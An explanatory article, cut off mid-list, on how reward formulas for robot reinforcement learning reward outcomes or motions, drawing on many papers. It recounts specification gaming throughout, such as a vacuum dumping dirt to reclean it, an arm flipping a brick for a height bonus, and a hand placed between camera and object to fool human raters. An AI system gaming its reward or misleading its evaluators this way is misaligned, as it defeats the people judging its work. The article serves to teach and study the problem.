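# Rewarding outcomes or rewarding motions: how robots are told what to learn

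## What a robot's reward can measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher total rewards. Roboticists use the method to teach arms to grasp and legged machines to walk, mostly where writing out the right movements by hand is too hard. They write a formula for the reward instead, and the robot gets better at whatever the formula measures, which may not be what they intended.

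Suppose a robot's job is to put a cup on a shelf. The designer can base the reward on the cup, giving 1 if it stands on the shelf and 0 if it doesn't. Or the designer can base it on the arm, rewarding the robot when its hand moves closer to the cup or its joints follow a recorded movement. Many rewards combine the two.

### The learning loop

At each short time step, the robot is in some state s, which includes its joint angles and speeds and the positions of the objects around it. It picks an action a, such as a target angle or a torque for each joint. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the robot receives a reward r. The rule that turns what the robot observes into its next action is the policy, now usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit.

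Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.98, a reward 100 steps away counts about 13% as much as an immediate one. The robot can therefore learn to accept a small penalty now for a larger reward later, and finishing early increases its discounted reward.

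Learning this way takes a lot of practice, even on easy tasks. Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019), in *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated UR5, a commercial six-joint arm, to bring its hand within 10 cm of a random point, with no object to pick up. Each training run took 20,000 episodes of up to two seconds, or at most about eleven hours of movement. They also ran 100 test episodes after every 100 training episodes, which doubled the time, and repeated each experiment five times, for a total of up to 110 hours of arm time per curve on a graph. On a real robot, a person would also have to clear up after failed attempts, and an untrained policy can damage the arm by throwing it about.

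Most training starts in a simulator, which can run faster than real time and resets itself. A simulator also makes the reward much easier to compute. *Robotic Manipulation*, a set of MIT course notes, shows how to turn a simulation into a training environment in which the user can write the reward as a simple function of the simulator's record of the scene. That record includes, for example, the exact position of a cup, which a real robot has to estimate, usually from cameras.

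### States, actions and whole trajectories

The simplest reward, r(s), depends only on the state. *Reinforcement Learning for Learning of Dynamical Systems in Uncertain Environment* (2019), a tutorial, gives the example of chess, where the reward is positive for every position in which the program has won, negative for every loss, and zero for a draw. A reward can also depend on the action, r(s,a), so that different actions in the same state can earn different rewards. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) defines r(s,a) as an average, because the same action in the same state can have different results. A common variant, r(s,a,s′), also depends on the state that follows.

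These rewards all score one step at a time, with no memory of earlier steps (the technical word is "Markov"). The alternative is to score the whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) let a designer rank trajectories, so that a task can include how the robot reaches a goal as well as whether it does. One of their examples is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point in under twenty. They proved that for some tasks of this kind, no step-by-step reward produces the right ranking.

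A step-by-step reward can't always express an instruction that depends on past actions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example "always go in the same direction", which a robot can follow by always going left or always going right. A step-by-step reward determines which actions are best in each state separately. If left and right are both best everywhere, a policy that goes left in some states and right in others is just as good under that reward, even though it breaks the instruction. The designer can get round this by making the state record the first direction taken. But the state grows with everything the robot has to remember, so Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards on full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

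Another example from the same paper bears on how designers penalise motion. A robot passes through two situations, and in each it can take a plain action or a less welcome one. The designer will accept any policy that uses the unwelcome action at most once, so three of the four possible policies are acceptable. No step-by-step reward can make those three equally good and the fourth worse, because if using the action once doesn't change the total reward in either situation, using it twice doesn't either. A small penalty on each use ranks the fourth policy last, but it also ranks the policy that never uses the action above the other two, which the designer never asked for. In the same way, a penalty on every abrupt movement favours policies with none, even if the designer would happily have tolerated a few.

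### Sparse and dense rewards

Deciding whether the task counts as done takes a success test, a yes-or-no condition such as "the cup stands upright on the shelf". A sparse reward pays only when the robot meets that test. A dense reward gives some signal at every step. Lewis and colleagues used a formula that contains both:

r(s,a) = −(distance from hand to goal) − ‖a‖² + 100 × (1 if the hand is within 10 cm of the goal, otherwise 0)

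With the last term alone, the reward would be sparse, and an arm that never reached the goal by chance would have nothing to learn from. The distance term guides the arm by raising the reward as the distance shrinks. Adding reward for progress is known as shaping. Following earlier work, Abel and colleagues distinguish two roles for reward: defining the task and providing "bread crumbs" that help the robot learn it. One formula often does both, so the reward for progress counts towards the total just as the reward for the task does.

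The benefit of rewarding intermediate progress is hard to predict. Lewis and colleagues found that their robot arm learned better with a dense reward than with a sparse one, and noted that earlier work had suggested the opposite.

The ‖a‖² term in Lewis and colleagues' formula penalises large actions. This makes sense when actions are speeds or torques, since large ones tend to be sudden and jerky. But in these experiments the actions were target joint angles, so the term penalises the arm for its pose, even when it holds still, and doesn't measure how jerkily it moves. With the angles in radians, staying in one of the two starting poses incurs a penalty of about 3.1 per step, while being half a metre from the goal incurs 0.5. They concede that the term is open to objection when actions are joint angles, but keep it by analogy with the other kinds of control.

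### Which rewards count as outcomes

Back to the cup. Here are four quantities that the designer could put into the formula, with a simple reward for each.

| Quantity | Example of a reward | Form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State of the cup | 1 if it stands upright on the shelf, otherwise 0 | r(s) |
| Position of the hand | minus the distance from hand to shelf | r(s) |
| Joint torques | minus the sum of the squared torques | r(s,a) |
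| Path | minus the average gap between the hand's path and a recorded one | whole trajectory |

Only the reward on the cup depends on the cup, but the reward on the hand has the same mathematical form, because the hand's position is also part of the state. We therefore can't tell from the form whether a reward concerns the result or the movement. The same problem can also be written with different forms of reward. In an exercise on aimacode, a site of exercises for a textbook on artificial intelligence, students convert a problem with rewards r(s,a,s′) into one with r(s,a), and that into one with r(s), without changing which policies are best. The first conversion averages over the possible next states. The second can work by adding the last action to the state, which would then include, for example, the torque just applied.

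The designer's purpose determines whether a reward is an outcome reward or a motion reward. An outcome reward depends on the state of the world that the designer wants to bring about, while a motion reward depends on the robot's own actions, joint states or path, whatever they achieve. If a walking robot has to reach a door, its position is the outcome. In the task that Lewis and colleagues studied, the hand's position is the outcome, because the whole job is to reach the point. The same distance formula becomes a motion reward in the cup task, because moving the hand to the shelf achieves nothing if the cup is still on the table.

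A rough test is whether the designer would still want what the reward measures if the rest of the task had failed. Low torque is a mixed case. It saves energy and reduces wear on the joints, which people want for their own sake, but an arm could minimize wear by never moving.

### The vacuum cleaner that makes its own dirt

The best-known argument for rewarding outcomes comes from Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence. They consider scoring a robot vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. In a footnote, they warn that a clever machine would bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In a later edition of the chapter, the machine repeatedly dumps its dirt back on the floor and cleans it again. That edition suggests a better measure, which awards one point for each clean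 square at each time step, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise. The general rule is to design the measure around "what one actually wants in the environment" rather than "how one thinks the agent should behave". Lecture slides from Drake University use the same two measures to teach the rule.

The rule seems right to me as engineering advice is not something the example can establish alone, however.

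 Put more plainly, the rule is sensible, but the dumped dirt is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

The example contrasts "dirt cleaned up", which counts an act, with "clean floor", which describes a state. But a count of dirt cleaned up does not reward motion, because it doesn't depend on where the robot drove or how it moved. The count fails because it rises when dirt leaves the floor but doesn't drop when dirt comes back. A robot that cleans up ten crumbs, dumps them and cleans them up again earns 20 points. If it lost a point for every crumb that returned, it would end with 10 points however many times it repeated the cycle, because the gains and losses would cancel. The total would then depend only on the difference between the floor's state at the start and at the end.

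The code for the University of Washington's *The Vacuum World*, a small simulation on a course page, includes this repair. The description lists a reward of 100 points for each piece of dirt vacuumed up, as if the program counted each act of vacuuming. But the program counts the pieces of dirt inside the machine, so dumping them would lower the score, though the simulated machine can't dump dirt. Carrying in fresh dirt from outside, the 1995 trick, would still raise the score if the machine could do it.

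So the example supports a narrower lesson, that a robot shouldn't be rewarded for an event it can undo without penalty and then repeat. A true motion reward for a vacuum cleaner would be something like metres driven with the suction on, which the machine could earn on a spotless floor. The rule as worded covers that case, but the dumped dirt is little evidence of how often such rewards fail in practice.

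The clean-floor measure also has a flaw, because it doesn't penalize needless movement. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a world of two squares and a machine that sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. With one point per clean square per step, no policy has a higher expected score, yet the machine keeps moving between the squares after both are clean, until time runs out. Adding a one-point penalty for each move would discourage this, because once both squares are clean, the machine would earn one point per step while a machine that stopped would earn two.

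Outcomes are also harder to measure. As Russell and Norvig noted in that same footnote, weighing dirt is easier than judging how clean a floor is. Similarly, the sensors in a robot arm's joints measure the joint angles directly, but they don't detect whether the cup is on the shelf.

### Specification gaming

The vacuum cleaner's trick is an example of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. They had collected around 60 examples by then. They attribute the problem to the specification, not the learning algorithm, which works as intended. A better algorithm can even make specification gaming more likely, since a weak one may never find the loophole.

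Outcome rewards can also produce unintended behavior. One robot arm, rewarded for the height of a Lego brick's underside, flipped the brick over instead of stacking it. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics.

The choice between rewarding outcomes and rewarding motions is therefore a trade-off. An outcome reward doesn't specify how to reach the result, so a robot arm rewarded only for getting a cup onto a shelf may find a grip that nobody thought of, or it may learn to fling the cup. A motion reward specifies the movement, but the arm can trace the recorded path perfectly with an empty hand. Russell and Norvig describe similar behavior in a dung beetle, though they use it to make a point about built-in knowledge. The beetle fetches a ball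 of dung to plug its nest, and if someone takes the ball away en route, it continues to the nest and makes the plugging movements without the ball.

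## Rewarding the state of the object

To reward an outcome, the designer has to turn a phrase like "the cup is on the shelf" into a success test that a program can compute. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), which describes a robot hand that learns a skill from one video of a person, has a typical one. When the hand's job is to pick up an object and set it down on a target, an attempt succeeds only if all of these hold:

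- the object rises more than 5 cm above its starting height
- it ends up within 7 cm of the target
- its final height above the target is less than its own height plus 1 cm
- the contact force on the hand has dropped below 0.1 newtons, about the weight of 10 grams.

The last two conditions rule out a hand that hovers over the target while still holding the object. The first rules out shoving the object across the table. For pouring, the hand must keep holding the object, so the test requires a contact force above 1 newton and a tilt of more than 90 degrees. Pushing has no lift condition, and only the object's final pose counts.

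Even a test this careful barely constrains the motion. Suppose a robot has nine joints and receives a new speed for each of them 150 times during an attempt. That makes 1,350 numbers, while six are enough to describe a rigid object's position and orientation. A huge variety of motions leave the object in the same state, and a reward based on that state is the same for all of them.

### Stacking Lego bricks

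In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) used a robot of this kind, a simulated arm with six joints and three more in its fingers. They wanted it to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The simulator supplied the bricks' exact positions and orientations, so the policy didn't have to find them with a camera.

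Popov and colleagues first gave a reward of 1 for every time step in which the task was complete and 0 for every other step. With this reward, the arm learned to lift a brick, and to stack one if the attempt started with the brick already in its grip. It made no progress on the full task of picking up a brick and stacking it, because random movements almost never grasp a brick, line it up and put it in place. The researchers therefore added rewards for the earlier stages.

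| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach | the point where the fingertips would meet is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | the first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | the bricks are stacked | 1.00 |

They also wrote two terms that change smoothly with distance. One rises from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approach the brick, and the other rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches its place on top of the second brick.

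With the grasp bonus added to the stacking reward, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching sped this up, but the arm did not progress beyond grasping. It learned to stack only with the full set of reward terms. The trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated attempts from random starting positions.

### The grasp bonus and the flipped brick

A grasp is awkward to define, so Popov and colleagues used the brick's height as a stand-in. They justified this in their reward table by noting that a height of 3 cm "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But in one version, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm got the bonus by flipping the brick over.

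The popular version of this story gets the reward slightly wrong. The arm received a fixed bonus once the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up, and extra height earned nothing. In the blog post by Krakovna and colleagues, the arm receives a reward "for the height of the bottom face", which sounds as though more height meant more reward. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why the arm didn't put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the bottom face further. One of the post's authors replied that the bonus was fixed, so an easy flip was worth as much as a difficult upside-down stack.

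The loophole was in a shaping reward for an intermediate step: nobody wanted a brick 3 cm above the table for its own sake. The reward for stacked bricks was a separate term worth four times as much, and Popov and colleagues don't report that the arm ever exploited it. The flip is therefore weaker evidence against outcome rewards than it appears in most retellings, but it is good evidence that a proxy for an intermediate step needs to be designed as carefully as the test for success.

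Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point would have closed this loophole. When a brick lies on the table, its lowest point is at table height whichever way up it is, so flipping it would have brought no reward.

Krakovna and colleagues also suggest a fuller description of the finished stack, in which the red brick's top face is above its bottom face and the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue brick. A gripper could still satisfy this description by holding the brick in place. The force condition in *Video2Sim2Real* is meant for such cases.

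### Why holding can beat stacking

Popov and colleagues encountered two other failures while designing the reward. In one, the arm learned a grip unsuitable for stacking, presumably because any grip earned the same bonus. In the other, it picked up the brick and kept holding it, because stacking it would have meant losing the grasp reward before the stacking reward began.

A little arithmetic shows why holding can be the better choice. Suppose n steps remain. Holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, or 0.25n in total. To stack it, the arm has to go k steps without any reward, and then it succeeds with probability p and earns 1 per step for the rest of the attempt. If we ignore discounting and assume that a failed try earns nothing more, trying to stack is worth

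p(n − k).

With 100 steps left, 10 steps without reward and a 20% chance of success, trying is worth 0.2 × 90 = 18, and holding is worth 25. Holding is the better choice unless the arm's chance of success is above about 28%. An arm that is still clumsy will be below that, and if it learns to hold, it gets little of the practice that would help it improve.

The calculation is a bit too pessimistic, since an arm that drops the brick may be able to pick it up again. But late in an attempt, even an arm that always succeeds would earn more by holding the brick than by stacking it. With 13 steps left, it would earn 3.25 by holding and 3 by stacking.

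The only reward with which the robot learned the full task included the smooth distance term, even though by the same reasoning this term should have made things worse. An arm that hovers right next to the stacking position earns nearly 0.5 per step, so with 100 steps left it would need a 56% chance of success to justify trying. The term probably helped because it leads the arm to bring the brick so close to its destination that even random movements sometimes finish the job, which reduces k and raises p. With k = 2 and p = 0.6, trying is worth 58.8 and hovering at most 50. Judging a shaping reward therefore means considering which behaviours the robot is likely to stumble on while it learns, as well as which would earn the most.

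### Getting a first success

Popov and colleagues also trained the learner without the bonuses. They let a controller that could already stack bricks run for a random number of steps, then had the learner take over. Some attempts therefore started a moment before success, when chance movements were often enough to finish the task. With these starting points, the plain reward for stacked bricks worked in every training run within a million steps, or less than an hour of practice on 16 simulated arms. Starting some attempts with the brick in the gripper wasn't enough. The drawback is that this method needs a controller, or a human demonstrator, that can already do the task.

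Much current work relies on demonstrations for a similar head start. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. Developers first train it to imitate recordings of people operating robots, and it then succeeds some of the time. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained such a model further with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, and no bonuses for progress.

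Their learning algorithm has the model make eight attempts from the same starting situation, then scores each attempt against the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score is zero and there is nothing to learn from, so Li and colleagues discard the group.

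The first success therefore has to come from the demonstrations. On five simulated tasks, a model trained without demonstrations of those tasks had a 0% success rate both before and after reinforcement learning. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000, from 28.2% to 50.4%.

The hardest task for the model with 100 demonstrations was picking up two bottles, where it went from 1.2% to only 4.3%. If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success, only about one group in eleven contains any success at all. The model with 1,000 demonstrations started at 29.7%, where about 94% of groups contain both successes and failures, and it reached 68.3%. (These group figures are rough, because the model acts more randomly in training than in the tests that produced the percentages.)

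The simple reward worked well when the model had a reasonable start. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, it raised average success from 91.0% to 99.1%. When the model had seen only one demonstration per task, average success rose from 48.9% to 96.9%. On four tasks with real robot arms, it rose from 17.5% to 38.5%, although all the training took place in simulation. This was a large improvement, but the robot still failed most of the time.

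### Pushing instead of grasping

One of the simulated tasks was to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After reinforcement learning, the model pushed the can into place instead. It did something similar when the task was to place one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut" and explain that it was possible because pushing and grasping receive the same reward if they succeed.

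They describe pushing as more efficient. It may be, but their reward didn't favour efficiency, except that the robot had to finish within the time limit. The robot more likely switched to pushing because it succeeded more often that way, without the risk of losing its grip on the can.

Li and colleagues had also removed a common penalty on drifting from the starting model's behaviour (the "KL penalty"), partly because it might discourage new methods. *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that SimpleVLA-RL did poorly at folding a shirt and that its training sometimes became unstable, and attributes this to the missing penalty. That explanation is tentative, because the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, who don't seem to have isolated the penalty's effect.

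Pushing the can is a perfectly good solution if the designer only wanted it to end up next to the pot. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, from Move 37, a surprising and brilliant move by the Go program AlphaGo, to the flipped brick, and add that there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. The pushed can and the flipped brick are easy to tell apart, though, because the can does end up next to the pot, while the brick isn't stacked.

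The object's final position usually isn't quite all the designer cares about. Pushing a sealed can across a bare table is fine, and possibly safer than lifting it, but an open can of soup might spill, or a glass in the way might fall over. If the pot is on a raised stove, pushing won't work at all. The designer may also have wanted the robot to practise grasping for later tasks. It helps to ask what could go wrong with the new method that couldn't go wrong with the old one, in the places where the robot will work.

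If lifting matters, the designer can require it in the test, as *Video2Sim2Real* does with its 5 cm condition. A can that was pushed rather than lifted would then count as a failure. But the condition also excludes every good method that doesn't involve lifting, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so the designer should have a better reason for including it than that the demonstrations involved lifting.

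### Adding a cost for time

If every success gets a reward of 1, a slow robot scores as well as a fast one. *PolicyTrim* (2026) criticizes earlier uses of the same group-scoring method on VLAs for this, and adds that learning stalls once nearly every attempt succeeds, because the rewards in a group are then all the same.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used a reward that depends on both success and time. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and π∗0.6 is the name of their VLA. At each step the reward is

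- 0 if this is the last step and the attempt succeeded
- −C if this is the last step and the attempt failed, where C is a large constant
- −1 at every other step.

They don't discount later rewards, so a success after 5,000 steps has a return of −5,000 and one after 7,500 steps has a return of −7,500, which makes the faster success better. The penalty for failure, C, has to be large to stop the robot from giving up. If C were 1,000, an attempt that failed after 100 steps would score −1,100, higher than either success.

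Nothing in this formula is specific to shirts or coffee, so it works for any task in which someone can judge whether an attempt succeeded. Human raters judged the attempts here, while other systems use a network trained to judge them from camera images. Amin and colleagues trained a separate network to predict how many steps remained until success, and used its predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected. They trained the VLA on both good and bad actions, with the label as an extra input, then ran it with the label set to "positive".

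They tested the result on real robots that made espresso with a commercial machine, folded laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. After the model practised on the robots, its successes per hour more than doubled for espresso and for a mixed set of laundry, and its failure rate fell by about half. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the mixed laundry.

We can't credit the reward with all of this, because the model also learned from human operators who sometimes corrected the robot. But when Amin and colleagues left out the corrections for folding T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour still rose by 50% over two rounds of practice.

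In another experiment, they used a stricter success test to correct a folding mistake. They laid a T-shirt on the table in a position from which the robot often folded it with the collar facing down, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot passed 97% of the time. It needed no new demonstrations or corrections, and nobody had to work out which movement caused the mistake.

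### Changing the robot's body

A reward based on the object's state can also be reused if the robot's body changes. If an engineer fits a longer forearm, the old joint movements will put the cup in the wrong place. The engineer will need to retrain the robot but can use the same reward, because the goal is still to get the cup on the shelf.

A reward on actions can fail when the effects of those actions change, even if it worked perfectly before. For example, a cart might run on a track with its goal at the right-hand end. Its right motor moves it one metre to the right, and its left motor moves it one metre to the left. A designer could give the cart 1 point for being at the goal, or 1 point each time it uses the right motor and −1 each time it uses the left. Either reward teaches the cart to drive to the goal. If someone then swaps the wires, the right motor moves the cart left. Under the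 first reward, the cart can learn to use the other motor. Under the second, it learns to drive away from the goal, because it still earns points for using the right motor.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made this precise. They studied programs that watch an expert and try to infer the reward the expert is pursuing. The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. In particular, for any function Φ of the state, the reward

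r̂(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

has the same best policy as r. (This is called potential-based shaping.) If each action always has the same result, T(s,a), a program can replace s′ with T(s,a) and write the extra terms as a reward on the action:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(T(s,a)) − Φ(s)

The old machine's behaviour, T, is now part of the reward. If the body or surroundings change, an action leads somewhere new, but its reward is still based on where it used to lead. In the cart example, Φ is the distance travelled to the right and T is the original wiring.

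Fu and colleagues proved two results for the case in which the true reward depends only on the state. First, if a program infers a reward that also depends only on the state and explains the expert's best behaviour, that reward matches the true one up to a constant and stays valid however the dynamics change. This result requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Second, a reward that stays valid under all possible dynamics must depend only on the state.

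They then tested their method in simulation. In one test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze, and after training they moved the opening from one side to the other. Only their method, restricted to rewards on states, still led the point to the goal consistently. Rewards that included actions favoured the old route, which was now blocked.

In the other test, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, then had its two front legs shrunk and disabled. With the inferred state-only reward, it learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs, and scored 130.3 on average. A policy copied from the healthy ant scored −58.8. Training on the true reward scored 315.5, so the inferred reward was far from perfect. An older method did badly on the injured ant even when restricted to states (−43.4), which shows that the restriction doesn't help if the program fails to infer a good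 reward.

Restricting the reward to states may also hurt performance when nothing changes. On an intact simulated cheetah, the state-only version of the method scored 892, while the version that could also reward actions scored 1,839. Part of the reason may be that a reward on states alone can't penalize effort.

A reward that depends only on the state can still be a motion reward, such as one for holding the elbow at 90 degrees. The robot could still learn to do this with a different forearm, but its hand and the cup would end up somewhere else. The theorems guarantee that the inferred reward matches the true one, but they don't help if the designer wrote down the wrong goal.

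### Force, damage and disturbed objects

A robot arm may leave a cup in the same place whether it slams the cup down or sets it down gently. If the success test checks only the cup's position, the arm passes either way, even if it knocked over a glass in the process.

Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, looked for such problems in seven recent robot models, across 90 simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks. They found that successful attempts can still involve unsafe behaviour, and that models with higher success rates aren't necessarily safer. Many of their rules concern the order of events, for example that a grasp must stay stable until release, or that clean dishes must not touch a gripper that has handled raw food until someone or something has sanitized it. In their notation, the rule for letting go of an object is

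□(released → ◇settled)

which means that whenever the robot releases an object, the object must eventually come to rest safely. A snapshot of the final scene often can't settle whether the robot obeyed a rule like this. The checking program has to remember what happened earlier. A designer who wanted to use such a rule in a step-by-step reward could add that memory to the state, just as for the instruction "always go in the same direction".

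*SafeStage* (2026) splits the success rate into safe and unsafe successes. If a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts but breaks a safety rule in 24 of those successes, its success rate is 80% and its safe success rate is 56%. Counting violations alone would be misleading, because a robot that does very little will break few rules. *MANIGUARD* (2026) therefore also reports the violation rate among attempts in which the robot engaged with the task.

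It is harder to agree on what counts as a violation. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) tracks joints driven close to their mechanical limits, collisions by any part of the arm other than the hand, and the speed of objects, to detect when the robot has flung or dropped one. *PACT* (2026) counts unexpected contact by the fingers as a violation, and considers an object toppled if it tilts more than 60 degrees while the gripper isn't touching it.

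But contact isn't always bad. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) points out that a robot may touch the table while picking up a cup, or nudge something aside to reach its target. It proposes judging actions by their consequences, such as disruption or damage. This fits well with rewarding outcomes, because "the glass is still standing" is a condition on the state of the world like any other. Checking the final scene would still miss a hard squeeze that happens not to crack the cup, as well as gradual wear on the robot's joints.

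The simplest way to include side effects in the reward is to count an unsafe success as a failure. Amin and colleagues do this for espresso, where an attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee or drops the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the grounds. This makes successes rarer, which hurts most early in training. Suppose a robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts, but half of those successes are unsafe. With groups of eight attempts, as in SimpleVLA-RL, the stricter test cuts the share of groups with at least one success from 57% to 34%.

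The alternative is to keep the reward of 1 for success and subtract a penalty for each violation. The robot may then learn to do nothing. If a robot early in training succeeds in 5% of its attempts, causes one violation in 30% of them and loses 0.5 for each violation, its average reward per attempt is 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10, which is less than the 0 it would get for standing still.

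## Outcomes judged from camera images

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots without writing a reward formula. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one in each pair. A network learned to predict their choices, and its score became the robot's reward. In a grasping task, the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object. This looked like a grasp on camera, so the human judges approved it. Krakovna and colleagues include the case among their examples of specification gaming.

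A success test based on the object's true position would have given the hand no reward. But Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that the relevant quantities are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable outside simulation and specially instrumented workspaces. People can judge the attempts instead, as they did for Amin and colleagues, but one training run can take thousands of attempts. Many developers therefore use a reward model, a trained network that scores an attempt, usually from camera images and an instruction.

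### Training a network to judge attempts

The simplest method uses a network such as CLIP, which turns both images and sentences into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to images and sentences that match. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

r = (image · text) / (‖image‖ ‖text‖)

This method needs no robot data, but the match is crude. *MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared images of five simulated tasks from three camera positions and found that CLIP's lists of numbers grouped the images by camera position instead of by task. Irrelevant actions also earned small positive scores, which a robot can accumulate without doing the task.

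Newer reward models are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, with further training on robot videos. Most collections of robot videos show successes, so Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, made failures out of them in two ways. They kept a video and changed its instruction, so that a successful attempt at one task became a failed attempt at another, and they cut videos short, so that the task was only partly done. Their models take in the video of a whole attempt and score it from 1 to 5.

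They chose this scale after simulated policies learned faster when a trained model scored progress than when one gave a yes-or-no verdict. They also found that more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. On real robots, the larger of their two models trained better policies than Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though human judgements still worked better.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, also used real failures. Their model learned from over a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. For each frame of a video, it outputs the progress so far, between 0 and 1, and the probability that the task is complete. It's hard to say how far a failed attempt got, but easy to say that a successful one was better, so the model is partly trained to pick the better of two videos. To make more pairs, they played parts of successful videos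 backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. They also paired videos with the instruction for a different task, on which the correct progress is 0.

### Time as a stand-in for progress

Nobody measured the progress in those videos. For a successful demonstration, the label at frame t of T is simply

progress = t / T

If a person takes ten seconds to put a cup on a shelf and spends the first four reaching for the cup, the label is already 0.4 when the hand touches it. A model trained on such labels can learn to reward reaching for the cup as well as putting it on the shelf. The designer meant to reward an outcome, but the video shows both the robot's movements and the object, and both change over time.

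Progress on real tasks is also uneven. Zhang and colleagues note that it can jump when the robot completes a major step and stall during careful alignment, and that a model has to distinguish slow but useful work from no progress.

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, used time labels in steps of 0.1. Their trained model gave the exact label for 13.87% of test images and came within 0.2 for 50.58%. Its average error was 0.302. If the test images were spread evenly over the eleven levels, as the training images were, a model that always answered 0.5 would have a smaller average error, about 0.27. The learned progress reward still improved policies in simulation. Part of the error may come from the labels, since time isn't the same as progress. But the result also fits a warning from Zhang and colleagues that better policy performance doesn't prove that a reward measures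 progress faithfully.

### VLAC on a real arm

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model called VLAC to compare two images and say how far the second has advanced the task or set it back. The training label is the share of the remaining time that passes between them:

change = Δt / (T − i)

Here i is the first image's frame number, Δt is the number of frames to the second image, and T is the last frame's number. From frame 40 to frame 70 of 100, the label is 30/(100 − 40), or 0.5. If the two images are reversed, the label is negative, so a robot that undoes its work should lose reward.

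VLAC also gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the task is done. For training, Zhai and colleagues labelled the first 80% of each successful video "not done" and the last 5% "done". They left the frames in between unlabelled because it is hard to tell exactly when the task was complete.

They then used VLAC to train a real arm on four tasks: scooping rice into a cooker, unfolding a mat, moving a bowl onto a plate and sweeping rubbish off a table. The policy had already learned from nearly 100 demonstrations by human operators. Its success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 practice attempts, with no hand-written reward for any of the tasks. When eight arms practised the bowl task together, each needed 64 attempts, or about 25 minutes of movement, to reach an 80% success rate.

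The final success rates ranged from 80% to 100%, but each comes from only ten trials. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 94%. Human help during practice, such as extra demonstrations or restarts from difficult positions, raised the average from 88% to between 90% and 98%, depending on the kind of help. On the rice task, the success rate was lower with two kinds of help (80% and 70%) than without help (100%), though with so few trials this could be chance.

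The results show that a learned reward can teach a real robot useful skills. Zhai and colleagues report no comparison with a policy trained on human judgements, so it is unclear how much VLAC's mistakes hurt the robot's performance. A success rate also doesn't describe what the robot does when it fails.

### The wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, a recent preprint, looked at the failures. In their main task, a simulated arm faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open, and the instruction is to open the middle drawer. The simulator records how far each drawer moves, and from these records, which the reward model doesn't see, they sorted every attempt into one of three outcomes:

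- a success, if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open
- a wrong-object failure, if the task fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further
- another failure, in all remaining cases.

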